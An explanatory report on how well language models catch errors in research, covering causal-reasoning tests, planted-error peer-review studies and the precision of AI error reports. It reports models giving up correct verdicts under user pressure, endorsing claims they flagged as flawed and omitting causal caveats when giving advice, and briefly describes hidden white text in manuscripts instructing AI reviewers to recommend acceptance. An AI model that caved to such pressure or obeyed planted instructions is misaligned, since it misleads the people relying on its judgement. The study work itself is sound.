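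Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on the cases where the results differed, well above average. It may have reasoned about the settings or remembered some of the papers, which date back as far as 1991.

The strongest version of the parrot argument, that models can never derive a causal conclusion, is hard to reconcile with the results on renamed variables. It also seems unlikely because models can now trace flaws through research-level proofs, which are much harder than calculations like CLadder's. But a model that can derive a conclusion won't necessarily do so when a familiar answer is available.

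### Noticing a causal error without being asked

A model asked to summarize a paper has to detect on its own when a conclusion doesn't follow, without the hint that a causal question gives about what to consider.

Du and colleagues also introduced CausalPitfalls, a test that shows how much hints can matter by asking each question in five versions. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it, and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the pitfalls, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 60.7% of the available points on the easiest versions and 17.8% on the hardest. When it could write and run code, it scored 56.7% on the easiest and 32.8% on the hardest. Newer models would probably do better, but even the hardest version asks a causal question.

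Models can also report a well-known statistical pitfall that isn't there. Du and colleagues gave several models real data on Dutch research grants, in which men had a higher success rate than women. Every model either attributed the gap to gender bias or suggested Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues say neither explanation holds, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields and the differences within fields were small enough to be due to chance.

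*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models notice causal errors unprompted. Okumura wrote six short business scenarios in which a correlation didn't justify a causal conclusion. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. Okumura asked four models either to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" or to give advice for a management decision. The table shows how often they named a specific problem, such as a confounder. The last column comes from a second run, in which Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice from a causal perspective.

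| Model | Asked about causes | Asked for advice | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The models could find the problems but rarely mentioned them when asked for advice. In the one scenario where the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI, the models raised a causal problem in 34 of 40 responses. In the other five scenarios, where the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, they did so in only 1 of 200.

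The evidence was inadequate in all six scenarios, so a model that objected to every causal claim would have scored 100%. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models sometimes reject valid claims too. In a test with 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both rejected every invalid causal claim, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 60% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 90%.

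Naming a flaw doesn't always change a model's verdict. In another 1,000 cases, Geng and colleagues found that five older models named the flaw 77–91% of the time, but in about half of all cases, a model named the flaw and still endorsed the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in 55% of the cases, yet it accepted only 1.5% of a different set of 1,360 tempting but invalid claims. The gap between naming a flaw and rejecting the claim seems to depend on the cases and the scoring.

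Some models also abandon correct verdicts when challenged. Across 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3% after pressure from the user, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. A user who rejects a correct objection about a confounder may therefore be able to talk some models out of it.

### Causal claims in research papers

Causal claims are common in papers that may not support them. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports that 31% of 81,132 conclusions from observational studies, in which researchers didn't assign the treatment, contained a causal claim. A trained classifier identified these claims by their wording, distinguishing phrases such as "leads to" from phrases such as "associated with", so the figure doesn't measure how many of the claims were wrong. Some observational studies do support causal conclusions, and a cautiously worded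 conclusion can still depend on adjusting for the wrong variable.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) covers a related task, in which models detect exaggeration in a press release by comparing it with the abstract of the paper it describes. Direct causal claims were the hardest to judge. The task checks whether the two texts are consistent, so it wouldn't reveal an error they share.

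To judge the claim itself, a checker usually has to work out the causal structure, because few papers state it as fully as a CLadder question does. Models have found this difficult. Leading models struggled in *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested causal study design using 744 published social science studies without giving models a causal diagram. In *CausalGame* (2026), 30 models investigated 14 simulated scientific problems, and correlations misled them when the data contained hidden confounders or came from a biased sample.

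There is very little evidence on whether models object to causal errors in full papers without being asked. Okumura's scenarios are short and all concern the adoption of AI by organisations. Lee and colleagues gave models false findings without warning them, by changing the result of the first study, and average accuracy in predicting the result of the second was below 60%. But they scored only the prediction, so a model could have noticed the false finding without getting credit. SPOT, the collection of acknowledged errors in the last section, also provides little evidence because most of its errors involve equations, figures or mismatched data.

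A better test could adapt the paired drug-trial reports from the second section to causal errors. As in the two kidney-stone studies, both reports would adjust for the same variable and reach the same conclusion, but the conclusion would be right in only one. A model would summarise each report for patients, with no instruction to look for errors, and testers would count how often it objected to each conclusion.

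## Do models catch errors in the design of a study?

Random assignment would have prevented the error at the hospital whose surgeons chose the fittest patients, because chance would have decided who had surgery. But randomised trials can have other faults. Some are so common that reviewers use a checklist to find them, while others depend on the details of one study.

### Standard and study-specific flaws

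A standard flaw is one that a checklist names. One example is failure to conceal the allocation, which lets the doctors enrolling patients find out which group the next patient will join. A doctor who sees that the next place is in the placebo group may hold back a very sick patient until a place on the drug comes up, so the two groups differ from the start. Another is a lack of blinding. If patients or the people assessing them know who received the drug, their expectations can affect the results.

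*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* offers inexperienced reviewers a mnemonic, RAMbo. For R, reviewers ask whether the allocation was random and concealed and whether the groups were similar at the start. A stands for attrition, the loss of patients during the trial. A list like this helps a checker notice omissions, such as a report's failure to mention concealment, that don't make any of the report's sentences wrong.

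To find a study-specific flaw, a reader has to work out why this particular design can't support this particular conclusion. Suppose a trial tests whether a new sleeping pill prevents falls at night in nursing homes. The allocation is random and concealed, nobody knows who takes the real pill, and every resident completes the trial. Staff record a fall whenever a resident rings for help after one. The pill group has a third fewer recorded falls, and the report concludes that the pill prevents falls. A careful reader could object as follows:

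1. The record leaves out any fall after which the resident didn't ring.
2. The pill makes residents drowsy, and a drowsy resident who isn't hurt may go back to bed without ringing.
3. The number of recorded falls could therefore drop even if residents fell just as often.

The same conclusion could have been sound if the homes had detected falls with floor sensors, so a checker can't judge it without connecting it to how staff recorded falls. The boundary between the two kinds of flaw isn't sharp, because a checklist may include whether the researchers measured the outcome properly. But the checker still has to work out what was wrong with the measurement in this trial.

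### 607 reviewers and 15 models

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 peer reviewers at the medical journal BMJ. They removed the authors' names from three published trial papers and planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

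Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a standard flaw. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. Some had received training between papers, but it made little difference. The training was part of a trial reported earlier in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004).

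In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released a preprint that extended this test to 15 language models. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the models found between 53% and 96% of the errors in the 2008 papers, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest, while the human reviewers found 27%. The human figure is slightly lower than the human shares given above, possibly because it includes the minor errors.

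The models could have seen the 2008 papers, or discussions of them, in training. Rust's team therefore made a second set from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of these errors. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report, gives a single range for the models, 53% to 99%, which seems to combine the two sets. It also gives 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86% for GPT-6 Luna, and average times per review of 1.4 to 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

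Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the new papers as on the 2008 ones, so memory of particular papers can't explain its score. The three older papers contain only 42 planted errors, so a difference of three percentage points is little more than one error. The new trials don't rule out retrieval, though, because they contain the same types of error. A model trained on thousands of texts about trial methods has learned that allocation should be concealed, and it can apply that rule to a trial it has never seen.

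The 14 types seem to include biased allocation, missing ethical approval and problems with measuring the treatment's effect. Some of these may take several steps to expose, and a score for each type would show whether models did worse on those. But Opus 5.5 scored 99%, so it can have missed very few errors of any type. This is strong evidence that a model can apply known standards thoroughly to an unfamiliar trial, but much weaker evidence that it would notice the problem with the sleeping pill, which no standard describes in advance.

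### Were the models and reviewers doing the same job?

The 2008 reviewers didn't know that the papers contained planted errors, according to Geekweek. They were writing ordinary reviews. A reviewer advising an editor may see no need to list every fault, because a single serious one, such as biased randomisation in a trial, is already a good reason to reject the paper.

Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others, which suggests that reviewers did not often stop listing errors once they had grounds to reject. Rejecting reviewers may still have left out some faults they noticed, but reviewers who raised no serious objection probably missed most of the faults. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a finding that nearly a quarter of reviewers identified one error or none in a trial report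 that contained nine.

Other experiments have found similarly low rates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes another, at a machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The 27% is therefore a plausible estimate of what reviewers report in practice, though people looking for errors with a checklist and plenty of time would presumably find more.

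Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the test by Rust's team has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. A normal manuscript doesn't contain 14 inserted errors, and its reviewers also have to judge whether the work is interesting and whether the experiments address the right question. This objection limits the comparison as evidence about replacing reviewers, but it matters less for whether models can find methodological errors.

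The scores also depend on how vague comments are judged. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, used a fixed answer key to judge whether each review had found each error, and weren't told which model had written the review. The task is fairly simple, since the judge only has to decide whether the review mentions a known fault. But a review might say "the randomisation procedure should be described in more detail" when the key says that doctors chose the patients for each group. A strict judge would reject that as too vague, while a lenient one would count it. Both judges also come from the same company as the top scorer, so they may be likely to pick up the intended meaning of a related model's ambiguous comments.

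A test with judges from several companies suggests that such disagreements are uncommon. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They asked three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whether each review had detected each error. The three agreed in 93.5% of cases. One judge rechecked doubtful cases with the whole paper available, which reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges were right, and the researchers compared them with a human annotator on only one paper. Still, judging errors alone are unlikely to turn a poor score into 99%.

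### Errors that fit one paper

*FLAWS* (2025) tested models on 713 errors planted in peer-reviewed papers. Each error invalidated one of a paper's claims by changing something the claim depended on, so the errors differ from paper to paper. The best 2025 model found 39.1% of the errors when given ten guesses at each.

Language models wrote the errors, and a filter then removed easy ones. In an extension to papers outside machine learning, the whole procedure kept only 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 32% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left 115 errors. Filtering makes the test better at separating strong models from weak ones, but it also means that 39.1% is a score on unusually difficult errors, not an estimate of the share of all claim-breaking errors that models would find.

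In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Hamroun chose each flaw to suit the article's field, then asked four models current in October 2026 to review the articles. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

A flaw that fits a particular field may still occur in many of that field's studies. Cell biologists, like trial researchers, make some well-known mistakes, and a model's training data may describe them. But there are many more such mistakes than the 14 in Rust's test, and a checker has to identify which ones are relevant to the article it is checking.

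Hamroun also asked the models to review the unaltered articles. Three quarters of these reviews recommended major revision or rejection, but the share ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Such a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a design error.

Some planted design errors are also easier to catch than they look, because a checker doesn't have to work out what the design can support. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes an example from machine learning, where researchers train a system on one part of their data and test it on another. The original paper states that the two parts don't overlap. In the altered version, the researchers train and test the system on the same part, which would make its score meaningless. A checker could find the error by noticing that the section describing the experiment still mentions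 separate parts, or by recognising the altered sentence as a textbook mistake.

To test study-specific reasoning, whoever plants the error would have to change the design consistently throughout the paper and avoid mistakes that every textbook covers. In the nursing-home trial, this would mean replacing every mention of floor sensors with calls for help. *SciReview* comes close to this approach. Experts in each field plant a few conceptual errors that look plausible where they occur but have serious consequences, and they write down why each one is wrong. The rules exclude errors that a checker could find by looking something up. A judge can use the written explanations to check whether a model objected for the right reason, as well as whether it objected to the right passage.

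### Why are the scores so far apart?

The best score was 96% on the older papers in Rust's test and 39.1% on *FLAWS*. The two tests used different models, errors and scoring, any of which could contribute to the gap.

| Test | Models | Planted errors | What counts as detection | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's preprint, 2008 papers | 15, including Opus 5.5 | 14 fixed types | Two model judges with an answer key | 96% |
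| *FLAWS* | From 2025 | Each invalidates a claim; easy ones removed | Error is among ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Hamroun | Four current in October 2026 | One field-specific flaw per article | Review identifies the flaw | 60.5% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 12 systems, many using models from 2026 | Four types, from subtle to blatant | Majority of three model judges | 70.6% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. In Rust's test, the weakest and strongest models were 43 points apart on the same papers. Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar spread when they used the same one-sentence prompt to ask three models for a referee report on each astrophysics paper. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small open models trained specifically to review papers found at most 2.8% of the errors in either field. A year of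 progress in models could therefore account for much of the gap between *FLAWS* and Rust's test.

Instructions also matter, at least for some models. Zubeldia and colleagues repeated the test with a 978-line prompt that explained in detail how to check a paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 37.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's to 53.3%, but GPT-5.5's stayed almost the same, at 61.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently find many errors that it hadn't checked for or had left out of its answers in the first test. Similarly, the models in Okumura's business scenarios found causal problems mainly when asked about them. Because detailed instructions work like a checklist, they should help most with standard flaws.

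Newer models don't seem to explain the whole gap. Hamroun's models were about a year newer than those in *FLAWS*, and the best still missed nearly 40% of the flaws. Rust's team tested models in the same month, and even the weakest found 53%. The most obvious difference between these two tests is the type of error, since Rust's 14 types are standard in clinical trials, while Hamroun's flaws varied by field. The tests also used different models, which weakens the comparison. Two of Hamroun's four were open models, which tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones.

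The effect of scoring is harder to estimate. Ten guesses are generous for a paper with one planted error, but a referee report can contain more than ten points, and the extra ones don't lower a detection rate. On the other hand, *FLAWS* removed easy errors before testing, which lowers every model's score.

To separate the effect of newer models from the effect of error type, testers could give Opus 5.5 and one of the 2025 models both the *FLAWS* errors and the clinical trials, with the same number of comments allowed and the same judges. If Opus 5.5 scored above 90% on both sets, newer models would explain most of the gap. If it did so only on the trials, the type of error would matter more. The results so far suggest that both matter, and that a model that scores near 99% on standard flaws won't necessarily score as high on flaws that a reader has to work out from the study itself.

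### Withdrawn papers and reporting checklists

Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers make, so Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used papers withdrawn from arXiv, a website for research papers. They asked several reasoning models to look for critical errors and used other models to judge the answers. OpenAI's o3 did best, as it did on SPOT, the collection of acknowledged errors described earlier.

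Withdrawn papers are useful because their errors were serious enough to undermine the work. But most arXiv papers are in mathematics, physics and computer science, so many withdrawals probably concern a faulty proof or calculation, and a model could score well overall without being good at judging study design. Withdrawn papers are also an unusual sample. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that in 2022 journals had only about 20 retractions for every 10,000 published papers. Like other collections of natural errors, a set of withdrawn papers also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

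Reporting checklists are another source of real cases. CONSORT is a set of minimum recommendations for reporting randomised trials. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* examines how models differ when they judge whether published trials follow it. Most items require the model to check whether the report contains a certain piece of information, which is closer to searching than to tracing an argument.

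Tests of whether models can spot omissions in trial abstracts need a baseline, because the abstracts follow many of the reporting recommendations. In a sample of 463 abstracts from five leading journals, overall adherence was 67%. A model that marked every item as present without reading the abstracts would be right about two thirds of the time and find no omissions.

A trial can be well reported but badly designed. If researchers write that the enrolling doctors could see the allocation list, they have reported the allocation clearly, but their trial is at risk of bias. Another team may have concealed the list properly and forgotten to mention it. A CONSORT check would rate the first report higher, even though the second trial was better designed.

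The Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, is a set of questions for judging whether the way researchers ran a trial could have distorted its results. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) tested models with this tool between December 2024 and February 2025, using 29 trials from published Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments. Applying RoB 2 requires more reasoning than applying CONSORT. If 10% of patients dropped out, for example, the checker has to consider whether their reasons could be related to the treatment. But the tool supplies the questions, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could think of the right ones itself.

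### Why a better review may find fewer errors

King and Worthington (2026) compared whole AI and human reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Well-paid experts wrote the human reviews, which journal editors and authors had judged to be of unusually high quality. King and Worthington conclude that the AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of blind comparisons.

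These comparisons don't measure error detection. Suppose one reviewer of the nursing-home trial writes a polite, well-organised review with ten sensible suggestions about the statistics and the writing. Another writes only that the trial counted calls for help, which a sleeping pill could reduce by itself. An editor might reasonably rate the first review higher for thoroughness and tone, but a test of error detection would credit only the second, because only the second explains why the trial's conclusion doesn't follow.

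The overall quality of a review also has no answer key, so the choice of judge matters more than in Rust's test. Li objects that an AI judge may prefer AI reviews because models reason in similar ways. That objection doesn't apply to the former editors, who also preferred the AI reviews, but Li argues that they couldn't assess the reviews' scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. This second objection matters more for design errors, because a reader who hasn't worked through the design can't easily tell a decisive objection from a plausible one.

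Studies with other judges have given mixed results. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 BMJ Open articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Li reports that surveyed authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. But they ranked poor judgement of the big picture among the AI reviews' three main weaknesses, along with nitpicking and excessive length. Deciding whether a design can support a conclusion is a big-picture judgement, so a system could produce the preferred review and still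 judge designs poorly. Authors also aren't neutral judges, and Li concedes that they may favour reviews that require less of them.

### What a manuscript can't reveal

Some design errors leave no trace in the paper at all. Suppose one team plans to test whether a supplement improves sleep, tests only that, and finds an improvement with p = 0.04. A second team tests the supplement on 20 unrelated outcomes. If the supplement does nothing, each test still has a 5% chance of producing a result below the usual threshold of 0.05. The chance that at least one of them will do so is

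1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The second team also gets p = 0.04 for sleep, and it leaves the other 19 outcomes out of its paper. The two papers could be identical, although the first result is reasonable evidence and the second is nearly worthless. A checker that reads only the paper cannot tell them apart, however well it reasons. It would need outside information, such as a plan the team registered before the trial or a record of every analysis the team ran.

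The same problem arises if the analysis differs from its description. A paper may state that the researchers excluded patients under 18, while their program excluded everyone under 81 because somebody swapped two digits. If the paper doesn't report the patients' ages, the mistake can be found only in the program or the data. Invented data can also escape detection if the numbers are consistent.

Checking beyond the manuscript can reveal many possible problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. A failed reproduction doesn't always mean that the paper is wrong, since the agent may have misunderstood the method or lacked a detail that the paper omitted. But the agent could compare its own result with the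 published one. A checker can't do this for a clinical trial without the patients' data.

An error in a manuscript may also be an error only in how the study was reported. Гоменюк makes this point about the clinical trials in Rust's test, and suggests treating the models more like a spelling checker than a full replacement for reviewers. If a model reports that a trial lacked concealed allocation, the authors may be able to show that they concealed it but forgot to report it. In that case the model has found a real fault in the manuscript, but the conclusion about the drug still stands.

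## How many of the errors that models report are real?

Someone has to check each error a model reports before acting on it, and how much of that work is wasted depends partly on how rare errors are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims from published papers are wrong. A model finds 18 of them but also flags 5% of the 980 correct claims, which is 49. Of its 67 reports, 49, or 73%, are then false.

False reports dominate because sound claims vastly outnumber wrong ones. If *b* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* is recall and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

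precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the example, precision is 18/67, or 27%. Finding all 20 errors would raise it only to 29%, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 65%. To reach 90%, the checker could wrongly flag at most 2 of the 980 sound claims.

The same checker's reports would be much more reliable on students' first drafts. If 200 of 1,000 claims in the drafts were wrong, it would find 180 of them and wrongly flag 40 correct claims, so 82% of the errors it reported would be real. In a test where half the claims are wrong, 95% would be real. High precision in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the checker would be precise on published papers.

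### 872 reported errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, announced that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The same model found 99% of the planted errors in Rust's recent clinical trials. Handmer wrote that the audit had covered 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of them got only a shallow screening for problems such as retractions, copied text, leftover chatbot phrases and unfinished notes, which turned up very little. Only 659 papers got a detailed check, the 200 most cited and 459 added later, and all 872 reports came from these.

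Durrett, a computer scientist, works with astronomers including the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey, who looked at a few of the reports on papers Torrey already knew. The first was on *The origin and evolution of the galaxy mass-metallicity relation* (2015), by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues. Heavier galaxies tend to contain a larger share of elements such as oxygen, and this relation has changed over cosmic time. Ma and colleagues compared simulated galaxies with real ones and concluded that their simulations matched the observed change. According to the audit, the match "relies on mixing calibrations across redshift". Redshift indicates how far away a galaxy is, and so how long ago its light set out.

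Spelled out, the objection runs roughly like this:

1. Astronomers usually estimate a galaxy's oxygen from the brightness of certain colours in its light, using a formula called a calibration.
2. Different calibrations give different amounts of oxygen for the same galaxy.
3. The observations of near and distant galaxies used different calibrations.
4. Part of the apparent change over time could therefore come from the switch between formulas.
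5. The claim that the simulations match the observations is therefore an error.

The first four steps raise a reasonable question, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. Torrey thought the statement that the simulations matched the observations was perhaps generous, but found that the evidence supported it, so it wasn't an error. Torrey also objected that the model's proposed correction was hard to read and relied too heavily on a single calibration, PP04. Astronomers generally avoid relying on one calibration because individual calibrations are uncertain.

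Suppose, for example, that the simulations predict that the oxygen share doubled over ten billion years, that observations with mixed calibrations also give a factor of 2, and that PP04 alone gives 1.5. The calibrations disagree, but that shows the factor of 2 is wrong only if PP04 is reliable for both near and distant galaxies. A checker can do all the arithmetic correctly and still misjudge the factor of 2, because the judgment also requires knowing how far astronomers trust each formula.

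Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, having co-written a critique of its claim. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the model's own mistakes and that experts could spot them quickly. But Torrey chose familiar papers and examined only a few reports, so we can't tell from the analysis what share of the 872 are false. To estimate that, experts would need to check a random sample. If they checked 60 reports and confirmed 30, the share of all 872 that are real would probably be between 37% and 63%.

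The checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran on AI papers did better, with human reviewers confirming 83% of the reports they examined, possibly because its instructions limited it to objective mistakes such as wrong formulas. Whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgement, and a model that treats optimistic descriptions as errors can report a great many.

### When the answer key is wrong

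A checker can also report a false error because it relies on a faulty reference. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists re-examined models' answers to six widely used physics tests. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong did not reflect errors in the models' physics, but incorrect reference solutions, grading mistakes or ambiguous questions.

The physicists then corrected the references and repaired or removed the flawed questions. The table shows how this changed GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy over four attempts at each question.

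| Test | Before correction | After correction | Fall in the share of answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | From 52.7% to 21.3% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | From 39.0% to 12.8% |

The fall somewhat overstates the number of misjudged answers, because removing a flawed question also removes any real mistakes the model made on it. Even so, the results show how unreliable an error report can be when it rests only on a mismatch with a reference answer. Somebody has to work through the physics to find out whether the model's answer or the reference answer is wrong.

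### The right flag for the wrong reason

Some reports point to a real fault but describe it wrongly. In the nursing-home trial from the last section, staff recorded a fall only if the resident rang for help, and the sleeping pill may have made residents less likely to ring. A model might flag the sentence about recording falls but give a false reason, such as that the staff knew who was taking the pill. The researchers could easily refute that objection without fixing the real flaw.

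This would count as a success on a test that requires the model only to judge whether a paper is faulty or to identify the faulty passage. But the explanation suggests that the model hadn't traced the problem. Lack of blinding is a standard flaw, and a passage about measuring outcomes is a natural place to suspect it.

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, examined such explanations by hand. Their test, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three kinds of request:

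- write a mathematical word problem that meets several requirements, and solve it
- check each part of a claim against a piece of evidence
- decide whether a question can be answered or contains a factual mistake.

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent 90 hours marking and explaining the errors in the responses. Kamoi and colleagues then had 12 models judge the same responses. Even the best models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, missed most of the errors, and all 12 did much worse than people. The models' explanations were also unreliable. Open-source models often gave wrong reasons even when they correctly judged that a response contained an error.

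Some of those correct verdicts are probably due to chance. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses and 80% of the Llama 2 responses contained errors, so a model that flagged Llama 2's responses at random would be right four times out of five. Random flags on published papers, by contrast, would nearly always be wrong. When errors are common, a tester needs the model's explanations to determine whether it found an error or guessed.

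Current models are far stronger than those of 2024, but scoring their explanations is still difficult because it takes an expert in each subject. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) used models as judges for the withdrawn papers described earlier, but such judges depend on the detail in each withdrawal notice. If a notice states only that Lemma 3 is wrong, a judge can confirm that the checker objected to Lemma 3 but not that it did so for the same reason.

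Tests with planted errors can do better if the judge has a written explanation of each error, as in *SciReview*. The judge can then check whether the report contains each necessary step. For the nursing-home trial, the report would have to mention both that staff counted only calls for help and that the pill could reduce those calls. A report that mentioned only the first would get partial credit, and one about blinding would get none.

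### Can presentation mislead a checker?

*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, a Science News article (Ananya, 2026), reports that models might ease the burden on human peer reviewers but bring problems of their own. How much a successful deception reveals about a model's reasoning depends on the method. For example, an author might hide a line of white type in a manuscript telling AI reviewers to recommend acceptance. A model that obeyed would have followed an instruction from the wrong person, but it might still have understood the paper's argument.

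Well-written reports of flawed studies are a better test of whether a model follows the argument. The nursing-home trial has the same flaw whether its report is clumsy or polished, so a checker that worked through the design should object to both versions, while one that judged papers by their resemblance to good research might object only to the clumsy one. A tester could write both versions of 100 flawed reports and count how many flaws the checker caught in each set. If it caught 60 in the clumsy set and 45 in the polished one, presentation would have affected at least 15 of its verdicts.

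The tester should count specific objections and ignore the overall recommendation. Some models report a flaw and endorse the claim anyway, as the section on causal reasoning described. If polish changed only the recommendation, the model might have traced the flaw in both versions and then given it too little weight.

Kamoi and colleagues found that small differences in the prompt changed how well models detected errors. That is hard to explain if a model solves the problem again and reports any mismatch, because rewording the request doesn't change the answer. It would be easier to explain if the wording changed how much evidence of an error a model needed before reporting one. A prompt that asks for "any possible problems" might then produce more correct reports of errors and more false ones.

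### Filtering the reports

The simplest way to remove false reports is to run the checker several times and keep only the errors it reports repeatedly. Another way is to have a second model try to refute each report. The table shows the results of applying both methods to the 1,000 claims from the start of this section, assuming that each run makes its mistakes independently and that the second model rejects 44 of the 49 false reports and 2 of the 18 real ones.

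| Procedure | Real errors reported (of 20) | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Reported in any of three runs | 20 | 140 | 13% |
| Reported in at least two of three runs | 19 | 7 | 73% |
| One run, then a second model | 16 | 5 | 76% |

Keeping every report from three runs finds all the errors but nearly triples the false reports. Requiring agreement between runs helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent, but often they won't be. If a model relies too heavily on PP04, it may do so in every run, and a majority vote will keep the false report. In their 2024 tests, Kamoi and colleagues found no improvement from voting across repeated runs, combining several models, or giving the models steps to follow. Shared or repeated mistakes would explain the first two results.

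The same problem limits a second model. If 20 of the 49 false reports rest on a misconception that both models share, the second model may reject only 26 of the other 29. That leaves 23 false reports alongside 16 real ones, and precision falls from 76% to 41%. Bianchi and colleagues used a second copy of GPT-5 to remove false reports, and their 83% applies to the reports that remained. That figure alone isn't enough to determine how much the second copy contributed.

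Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, provide more recent evidence on combining models. From January to April 2026, their project used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies, far too many to check by hand. To find out whether models could check them, they created a classification of research errors called CRED and tested 80 model configurations. The first reasoning models had found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about 18 months later, the best models found five in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Combinations of mostly open-weight models found errors at low cost.

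However, the 99% recall was for papers with a single error, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, and the audit by Bianchi and colleagues suggests that real papers may contain several. Recall may have fallen because the checker stopped looking once it had found one serious error, or because one error made another harder to see.

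Ideally, a checker would also indicate which of its reports a person needs to check. If 95% of the reports it marked as "95% certain" were real, a user could act on those and inspect only the rest. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' confidence scores weren't accurate enough for this. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year. Producing reports now costs very little, so most of the expense is in checking which ones are true.

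Recomputing a disputed result with code can reduce that expense. Another report in the astrophysics audit concerned *How to model supernovae in simulations of star and galaxy formation*, a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues. According to the report, the paper's method for spreading an explosion's force through the surrounding gas doesn't conserve momentum exactly, though the paper claims it does. For example, an explosion in still gas might push 10 units to the left and 10 to the right, so the pushes cancel out. If a simulation then doubled one push and tripled the other, there would be a net push of 10 where there should be none. Anyone could run the paper's method on a few simple cases to see whether this happens.

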